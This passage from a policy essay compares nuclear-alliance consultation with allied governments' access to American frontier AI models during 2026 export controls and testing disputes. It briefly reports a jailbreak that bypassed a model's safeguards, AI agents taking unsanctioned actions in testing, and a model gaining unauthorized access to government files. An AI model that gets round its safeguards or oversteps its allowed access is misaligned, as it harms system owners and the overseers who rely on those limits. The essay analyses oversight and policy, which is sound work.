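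The law is therefore strictest about how warheads work, which is what a consulted party least needs to know. To judge a proposed strike, an ally has to know the target, the likely damage and how the enemy might respond. American officials could have shared much of the information that allies lacked in the 1950s, but chose not to. Even Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, the British deputy to the Supreme Allied Commander Europe, thought there was too much "United States Eyes Only" in the headquarters where he worked.

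South Korea has been negotiating over similar restrictions. The Washington Declaration of 2023 was partly meant to give it more insight into American nuclear planning, according to The Straits Times' *US, South Korea hold nuclear deterrence talks*. That December, Kim Tae-hyo, the deputy national security adviser, said the two governments were drafting guidelines on sharing and protecting sensitive nuclear information. The guidelines would also cover a real-time channel between the two presidents, according to The Asia Business Daily's *South Korea and the U.S. to Establish Nuclear Strategy Planning*.

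In June 2026 the two sides signed a separate document, the NCG Security Guidelines, which sets rules for protecting information. The Herald Business' *Seoul and Washington push back against China's tacit acceptance* calls the guidelines a foundation for deeper intelligence sharing, but the two governments' joint statement mentions no duty to share any particular information. The guidelines remove one reason for the United States to withhold information, but they also give it grounds to complain if it thinks South Korea has been careless.

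The United States reportedly made such a complaint that spring. In March, South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, told lawmakers that North Korea was enriching uranium at Kusong, a site that neither government had officially confirmed. A senior South Korean military officer then told the news agency Yonhap that the United States had restricted some satellite intelligence since the beginning of April but was still sharing information on missile activity. *Un ministru a spus public că în Coreea de Nord există un sit nuclear*, from the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, relays these reports and notes that no American agency had confirmed the restrictions.

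Chung said he had relied on public sources, including a 2016 American report, and President Lee Jae Myung defended him. A South Korean newspaper reported that the United States had also cited other grievances, including a proposed law on access to the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas. If these accounts are accurate, an ally can lose access to intelligence over a dispute that has little to do with keeping it secret. A government that relies on another country's intelligence may then become reluctant to discuss a threat in public, even when the facts are already known.

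Governments face a similar problem with AI companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during development and how their models performed in internal tests, but keep much of this to themselves. They have some legitimate reasons, such as protecting intellectual property and model security.

Governments know even less about models that a company uses only internally. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), regulators cannot independently find out which of these models exist, what they can do or how the company uses them. A right to request documents does not help a regulator that doesn't know the model exists. Laws in California and New York require large developers to submit confidential quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These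 summaries are useful, but the company writes them itself and has an interest in continuing to use the model.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes what such reports should contain, weighing the benefits of disclosing each kind of information against the risks. A fixed list would make omissions easier to notice, much as Carne's reports would have made it harder for a commander to present only one option.

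### Ways to narrow the gap

Security clearances are the most direct remedy. An allied official who can read the original intelligence does not have to trust a summary. But the government that holds the intelligence still chooses which documents to show, and the official may not be free to discuss them with the ministers who must decide what to say. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that workshop participants suggested a similar system for AI, in which the level of detail recipients get would depend on their clearance or legal mandate. The participants thought it would often be more useful to share the structure of a risk model, or how one event might lead to another, than its exact numbers, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. They also worried that developers would suppress warnings if disclosing a risk before fixing it exposed them to lawsuits.

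Liaison officers can learn things that are never written down, such as which options the holder has already rejected and which of its own officials disagree. In 1983, Michael Heseltine wanted a similar arrangement for Britain, with the Royal Air Force officer who accompanied American cruise missiles telling London whenever the missiles left base. But the holder can keep a liaison officer out of important meetings. Even Montgomery, who was deputy commander of the whole headquarters, complained about what the Americans kept from him.

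An ally that joins the holder's exercises can learn how the holder makes decisions and how its officers present a case. South Korean officials who have seen several requests in table-top exercises should be better at spotting an inflated one. But exercises can make the problem worse if officers use them to practice being persuasive, as they did at Fallex 68. The facts in an exercise are also invented, so an ally cannot learn from it how reliable the holder's information is in a real crisis.

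Independent tests rely on evidence that does not come from the holder. When North Korea showed pictures of a new plant for producing nuclear material in June 2026, VERTIC, a nonprofit in London that studies arms control verification, estimated that the plant could raise the country's uranium enrichment capacity by about 75 percent. South Korea can compare an estimate like that with what the United States tells it. It can check claims about an enemy's weapons this way, but not American war plans, because satellites cannot photograph them.

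A second source can also make the first more honest. Blume and colleagues describe work by Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, who showed that a receiver with two informed senders can sometimes learn the whole truth even though both are biased. The receiver compares their reports and, if the reports disagree, responds in a way that hurts the senders. Marco Battaglini later found that when the question concerns a single quantity, such as the level of a threat, this result depends on the receiver drawing implausible conclusions from a disagreement. The result is more robust when the question has several parts, because each sender may share the receiver's interests on some part.

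A government can test an AI capability directly, whereas no ally can test an American warhead. But it can test a company's model only while the company allows it, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, lost access in 2026.

These remedies improve an adviser in different ways. Clearances and liaison officers make an ally better informed but also more likely to repeat the holder's mistakes, since both now work from the same evidence. An ally with its own source may be wrong more often and still give the holder more new information. The best-placed adviser would have both the holder's evidence and its own source, which few governments can afford. Smaller allies could share the cost of testing, but their advice would then rest on the same results, so the holder would in effect get a single opinion.

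### When rivals cannot check each other

*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that some outside countries can benefit because the capability holders are ignorant about each other. The United States and China cannot credibly verify each other's AI capabilities or promises. A third state with technical expertise and ties to both could certify or audit systems, or help the two sides agree on standards. Tran's examples are South Korea, Singapore and India.

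Part of the argument is that even developers do not fully understand their models. Someone with full access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, may still be unable to explain a particular answer it gave. Tran compares this with medicine, where regulators have approved drugs based on clinical trials and later monitoring without knowing exactly how the drugs worked. An outside body could judge an AI model similarly, by how it performs and how carefully its developer tested it. The holder would then have less of an advantage over an outsider than the owner of a nuclear weapon has, because the weapon's owner knows what it does.

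The argument also fits Crawford and Sobel's model. Two rivals may have such different interests that neither believes anything the other reports. An honest third party could give each rival information that the rival would believe, and both might give the third party some influence over the rules in return.

But a certifier needs access, and a third state that sees only the rivals' paperwork can certify only the paperwork. Both rivals also have to trust it, and China may doubt the independence of South Korea, which relies on the United States for protection and for much of its intelligence about North Korea. Tran lists delay and hedging among the ways these states gain influence, but a country that deliberately keeps both sides unsure of its loyalties may find it harder to persuade them that its audits are honest.

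The influence Tran describes is mostly over standards, institutions and bargaining between states. A country that helps write the rules for testing AI models might affect many later decisions, as West Germany did when it helped draft NATO's nuclear guidelines. But that would not give it a say in whether an American or Chinese company releases a particular model. Its position would also weaken if the United States and China found a way to inspect each other directly, so it might not always want them to.

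## Allied governments and American frontier AI models in 2026

Britain has tried to gain influence over AI by becoming good at testing models it does not build, roughly as Tran suggests a third state could. The government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and under voluntary agreements the main developers have let it test their models before release. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts AISI's government backing at £360 million, or about $480 million. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), will receive about $10 million this year. The two figures may not cover the same period, but AISI is clearly the larger body.

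In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company kept it from the public. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says Anthropic gave it to 12 partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and to more than 40 other organizations. The scheme, Project Glasswing, let them use Mythos to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. US agencies also had access. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

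Until the summer, Anthropic alone decided who could use Mythos. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let US agencies test their most capable models for 30 days before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, notes that the US government would see these models before any other "trusted partner", and that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers. An allied government therefore cannot tell from the order which models it will have to wait for.

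### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of Glasswing partners. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

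A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the Commerce Department had sent the order. The order was an export control. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a license before giving any foreign person access, a step the law firm calls unprecedented. Some export specialists told Reuters that the legal basis was doubtful, because people use a model remotely and nothing physical leaves the country.

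The government acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor flaws that other models could also find. AISI had useful evidence on this dispute, since it had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. No public account mentions American officials asking AISI what it had found, or warning any allied government before the letter went out. The government did not consult its allies, who seem to have learned of the decision when Anthropic's customers did.

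Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, reportedly spent the following weekend trying to get Britain exempted. A source told The Telegraph that this had "zero chance" of happening, according to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*. An American official told the New York Post that it would make no sense to exempt even the G7 allies. These reports of a refusal rest on anonymous sources, and Starmer's spokesperson told Politico that Britain had not requested an exemption. vc.ru's *Премьер-министр Великобритании запросил у США доступ к Claude Mythos и Fable* (2026), a Russian summary of the press coverage, includes both accounts.

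Even if the reports are right, they may be weak evidence of Britain's standing in Washington. City AM also reported that the order was originally meant to make Anthropic withdraw the models completely while officials assessed them. Exempting a close ally, however valued, would have defeated that purpose. American officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for Britain alone, and they later lifted them for everyone.

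Allied leaders also raised the matter at the G7 summit in France that week. A Reuters report carried by The Nightly, *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*, described talks about broader access for "trusted partners". RUSI gives a less encouraging account, in which the Europeans were trying to join a conversation between the White House and Anthropic, and the leaders' meeting with the AI companies did not address the order and produced nothing conclusive.

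### How the controls came off

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, as first reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Four days later it lifted the export controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic said it was still working with the government to extend Mythos to more domestic and international partners.

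Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new classifier in those two weeks, a smaller AI system that screens for dangerous requests, and that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 percent of cases. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the change. Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside its testers, computing power for their research, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. The post contains no comparable promises to an allied government.

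The United States lifted the controls, as its allies had wanted. But Anthropic and American officials negotiated the terms, and there is little sign that the allies shaped them. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticized the episode's volatility and argued that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence that governments would need in a shared crisis.

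The Commerce Department also kept the power to withdraw access again, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). In July, CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter who said that Anthropic and OpenAI would now need explicit government approval for their lists of trusted partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called the companies' participation voluntary, according to TNW's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. After June, though, a company had good reason to think that the government could compel it to participate if it did not do so voluntarily.

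### Britain left out of testing

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again only to approved partners. The Financial Times then reported that comparable American organizations had received the model before its release but AISI had not. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the FT found that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before launch.

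AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic did not publicly explain its decision, so it is unclear whether it chose to leave Britain out or was following the government's wishes.

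Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, made the request. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* repeats a senior American official's explanation that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The White House did not respond, and British ministers never publicly acknowledged a general loss of access.

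The reported request was about who would test first, and did not bar Britain from testing afterward. But a developer has only a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. If American testers used all of that time, AISI would get the model no earlier than the public.

The order of testing also affects which governments can defend themselves first. The official told Politico that the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Britain and the United States use much of the same software, so a flaw that a model finds in American systems probably exists in British ones too. British agencies would have had to wait to search for it unless American officials told them where to look.

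### The October reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carried the news the next day and said that neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had commented. The same day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced in a London speech that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon".

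However, Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express, which carried Reuters' account of the speech, noted that the announcement did not specify all the models being tested. Narayan's statement confirms that AISI had access to some of the newest models, but not that Anthropic had resumed sharing all of its own.

The Telegraph credited Narayan's lobbying, while he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. In an interview with Bloomberg, carried by NDTV Profit, he was asked how long any agreement with the United States would last. He said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was confident that AISI could test the latest models.

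Of all the decisions that year, the reversal looks most like a result of consultation. British ministers made their case to the American government, which then reportedly changed its policy. But the administration might have wanted more testers anyway, because it seemed to be growing more worried about AI. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorized access to files on an Australian government website, and on 9 October Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents.

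### The December briefing

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, but they did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

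The United States briefed Britain. The cybersecurity news site The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid and affected algorithms in current use. The agency saw no immediate threat. It evidently knew enough to vouch for the finding, which most governments could not do from a statement that leaves out the algorithms.

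Britain was told about a discovery that others had already made and were handling. No report describes American officials asking Britain who else should know or what further research the companies should do. The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research. That request came from the American government alone, though a pause would matter a great deal to any country that uses the same algorithms.

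| Date in 2026 | Decision | What supports it | Allies' part in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | US bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic and a US official confirmed it | None known |
| Mid-June | US refuses Britain an exemption | Anonymous sources; Starmer's spokesperson denied any request | Lobbying, if the reports are right |
| 26 and 30 June | US restores access in two steps | Anthropic confirmed both | Raised access at the G7 |
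| 1 September | Anthropic keeps Mythos 5.1 inside the US | AISI's director confirmed it | None known |
| September | White House asks that US agencies test first | Press reports; a British official confirmed them | None known |
| October | White House drops the request | Press reports; Narayan confirmed access to some new models | British lobbying |
| December | US briefs Britain on cryptographic weaknesses | Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the finding | Notified |

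### Testing a model and deciding its release

Most of these disputes were about whether Britain could examine a model. Even a government with excellent access to a model can have no say in its release. AISI helped test Fable 5 for weeks, but Anthropic decided to launch it and the US government decided to suspend it.

AISI's findings may still change what a developer does. In the nearest known example, findings by government testers informed changes to Anthropic's safeguards in 2025 (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Better safeguards protect people in every country where the model is available, but Anthropic was improving a product it meant to sell anyway. There seems to be no public case of a developer canceling or delaying a release because of what AISI found.

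AISI's other published findings have drawn attention but have not visibly affected a release. In August its testers caught agents from OpenAI and Anthropic taking unauthorized actions in the lab, and the institute wrote about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, which was already in use. In September Anthropic withheld that model's successor from AISI, though there is no evidence that the criticism was the reason.

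Amazon's report in June had a much larger effect than anything AISI has published. Amazon's researchers found one jailbreak, and within days the US government had taken two models off the market. Anthropic built a new safeguard in response, even though it considered the finding minor. The report had this effect because it reached a government that could order Anthropic to act. AISI could have reported the same jailbreak, but the British government had no comparable power over the company.

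Timing also limits what testers can change. AISI has its own evidence, but it usually sees a model in the last weeks before launch, when the developer has finished training it and is preparing to sell it. NATO's Committee of Three would have wanted consultation to start earlier, when the developer was deciding what to train and which results would make it hold a model back.

ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* quotes the British government as responding to such worries that the country would keep testing the most advanced models and base its policy on the evidence. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, replied that an institute that depends on companies volunteering "has no teeth", and called for governments to require independent testing. Britain could pass such a law for models sold in Britain, but it would not have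 covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic did not offer there.

### What private assessors may publish

Some private organizations have recently obtained written terms for examining frontier models. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access much like its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

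OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

An assessor's right to publish also matters to allied governments, because officials in Tokyo or Ottawa can read a METR report without any agreement with Anthropic. But they cannot choose what METR studies, and a company may redact for security the passages a foreign government most needs. The terms protect an assessor's freedom to report on a model but do not give it a say in whether the company releases the model.

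### The European Union, Japan and the Emirates

Under the European Union's AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself or through independent experts, a legal power that Britain lacks. The Act states these powers publicly, while the threshold in Trump's executive order is classified.

The EU got Mythos later than Britain. Anthropic offered the EU access in early June after weeks of negotiations, but the export order blocked that access within days. When the controls ended, a European Commission spokesperson was still looking forward to "intensifying" talks with Anthropic. The EU could already use GPT-5.5-Cyber, a specialized OpenAI model, by then. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing Mythos 5 only in September and still did not have Mythos 5.1.

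One reason, RUSI suggests, is that developers are reluctant to give access to a body that also regulates them. AISI may have been more welcome because it could not punish anyone for its findings. If so, Britain gained access partly by giving up the power to act on what AISI found. The EU has so far refused a similar trade. Its spokesperson said in July that the bloc would talk to Washington about frontier models but that its "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

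Japan has created an institute like AISI and belongs to the same international network for sharing information about AI risks. But AISI was the only foreign government body to test Mythos in April, and there is no public sign that the United States consulted Japan about the June order. Japan is a close military ally of the United States and holds regular talks with it on nuclear deterrence, but this does not seem to have given Japan a special place in decisions about AI.

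The Gulf states can offer energy and sites for data centers. OpenAI has planned infrastructure in the United Arab Emirates and offered nationwide access to its chatbot there. The order of 12 June made no exception for the Emirates either. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that it was "very important" to include trusted and strategic partners in decisions about controlling the technology, so that governments would apply similar standards instead of having rules imposed on them. He was asking for almost the same kind of consultation that NATO's smaller members sought in the 1960s.

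### What Britain had to offer

Britain's skill in testing is the most distinctive of the three things it brought to these disputes. In April Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said that many countries were "extremely interested" in learning from AISI, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. Britain could threaten to withdraw, which would deprive American developers of a capable, free tester, but the threat is hardly worth making because Britain would lose its own access to the models.

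An ally's expertise also loses value over time if the country that has the technology can replace it. Britain's scientists helped it gain a right of consent over the use of the atomic bomb in 1943, but it had lost that right by 1948. Congress could reduce the need for AISI's expertise by funding CAISI generously, and developers could do so by relying on METR and similar organizations. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organization, called any British AI strategy that depends on AISI for more than two years "unserious". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

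Britain's second advantage is its intelligence relationship with the United States, mainly through the Five Eyes, which also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This relationship may explain why Britain heard about the cryptographic weaknesses so early, though no source establishes this. In October Britain and Canada agreed to use Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports about AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). Governments can use these channels to share information they would not give a civilian testing body. Five Eyes membership did not exempt either country from the order in June.

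Lobbying was the third, and its results varied with what Britain asked for. In June, Britain reportedly asked the United States to restore access to the models for British businesses and citizens, which would have required an exception to a security order within days of its signing. In October, it asked for one government laboratory to see models somewhat earlier, which required very little of the United States and might have given it useful test results. This suggests that an ally can win small requests by persuasion when the country that controls the models also benefits, but there are only two cases, and the political mood had changed between them.

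### Building with the Americans

Some people have concluded that allies will get a secure place only if they help build the models. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge proposed such a partnership before the disputes began, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). The United States and its allies would train frontier models together with private companies at a few heavily guarded facilities. The partnership would start with a pilot project, grow if that went well, then absorb the remaining frontier projects and eventually seek agreements with adversaries. Allies would join partly to get access to the advanced chips that training requires.

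Belfield expects such a project to be safer and more legitimate than one run by a single company or country. He bases his case on cost, projecting that frontier training could require a five-gigawatt data center by 2030 and cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could afford. An American government facing those costs might want allied money, electricity and land.

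In 2026 the United States showed little sign of wanting a partner. Trump told Axios, "We are leading everybody by a lot." American companies have continued to raise very large sums, and a country that is ahead and can fund its own AI development has no obvious reason to share decisions. Belfield's argument also depends on AI continuing to improve mainly through more computing power. If cheaper methods worked as well, the United States would need its allies' contributions even less.

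Even an American government that wanted the partnership would have to decide who could authorize a release. The planners of the Multilateral Force never settled that question for missiles, and Congress would probably not fund a project in which allies could outvote the United States. Because a model's files are easy to copy, each partner could in principle keep a set and continue using it after a dispute with Washington. For the same reason, the United States would probably insist on keeping the files on American soil.

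### Building without them, or bargaining

Middle powers could try to build their own frontier model. *Europe 2031*, a report that European researchers and investors published in the week of the June order, argues that a coalition of middle powers, including Britain, is the only plausible way to keep enough leverage to avoid exclusion (described in Key's *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain*). A coalition could at least share the cost, which no member could afford alone. Britain has set up a £500 million fund for domestic AI, and a private effort aims to add £1 billion for infrastructure. Together these would total about $2 billion, or 1 percent of the $200 billion at the low end of Belfield's range.

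Even a well-funded coalition would still depend on the United States, which already controls the export of the advanced chips it would need. Its members would also have to agree on who decides whether to release a model, and a small member might object to a French or German veto as much as to an American one. Chatham House doubted in June that the next model as capable as Mythos would come from outside the United States or China.

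A country could instead bargain alone, by controlling something the Americans need. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reported that Baroness Lloyd, speaking for the British government in the House of Lords, said its aim was to offer "technologies that no one else can do without". Belfield notes that many steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies in the world, which makes the idea more plausible. A government that hosts one of these companies has something it could withhold, just as Britain could have withheld its airfields when American bombers needed them.

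Such leverage is hard to use, though. An ally that stopped deliveries would hurt its own company, invite American retaliation in trade or defense, and give the United States a reason to find another supplier. Nor does an ally's contribution guarantee it access. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of chips and critical minerals, while the United States was still restricting their use of Mythos and Fable. They may have given up some bargaining power by signing before settling the terms of access.

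Chatham House recommended more modest cooperation, in which middle powers would share information about threats, set up teams to respond to attacks across borders, and negotiate with AI companies as a group. Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host emergency channels between governments. Most of this doesn't require access to a frontier model and could begin soon. But members can share only what they know. If AISI is the only member that has tested a model, the others depend on Britain much as Britain depends on the United States, and they might lose their information if a dispute between those two countries ended Britain's access.

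### Where the nuclear comparison fails

In 2026, American allies mostly wanted access to frontier models rather than control over them. In the 1960s, West Germany had asked for a say over American nuclear weapons because it feared what they would do to it. In June 2026, Britain and the EU wanted Americans to let them use a model, and a veto over release, the right that nuclear allies had valued most, would not have helped them get it. Allies may come to want a veto as well if a developer prepares to release a model they consider too dangerous. They would then be asking for more access to models and more control over them at once, and the first request would make the second less convincing.

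Control over the models is also divided, as control over warheads never was. Anthropic has custody of Mythos, but the US government can forbid it to serve customers. The government gave Anthropic no chance to argue before the order took effect, much as a state hosting warheads might fear being treated. An ally that loses access may therefore not know whether to blame the company or the government, as was the case for Britain in September.

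American officials resisted a nuclear veto by arguing that delay could invite a Soviet attack. Asking an ally's opinion before releasing a commercial model carries no comparable risk. A developer may lose customers during a delay, and officials worry about losing ground to China, but neither would happen within minutes. The executive order already sets aside 30 days for American testing, and AISI could work during that period, so lack of time is a poor reason to leave it out. The June suspension was more urgent, but even then the government could have telephoned London, as Kennedy did in 1962.

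Allies also have substitutes for an American model, which they never had for an American nuclear guarantee. When Anthropic checked the flaws in Amazon's report, it found that Kimi K2.7, a freely available Chinese model, could identify them too. A government that Washington turns away can use such a model, or one of its own, for much of its ordinary defensive work. RUSI points out that users' skill and the tools they connect to a model also matter a great deal. For the most difficult attacks, however, the best American models were still ahead, and British defenders could not use a less capable model to practice against Mythos 5.1.
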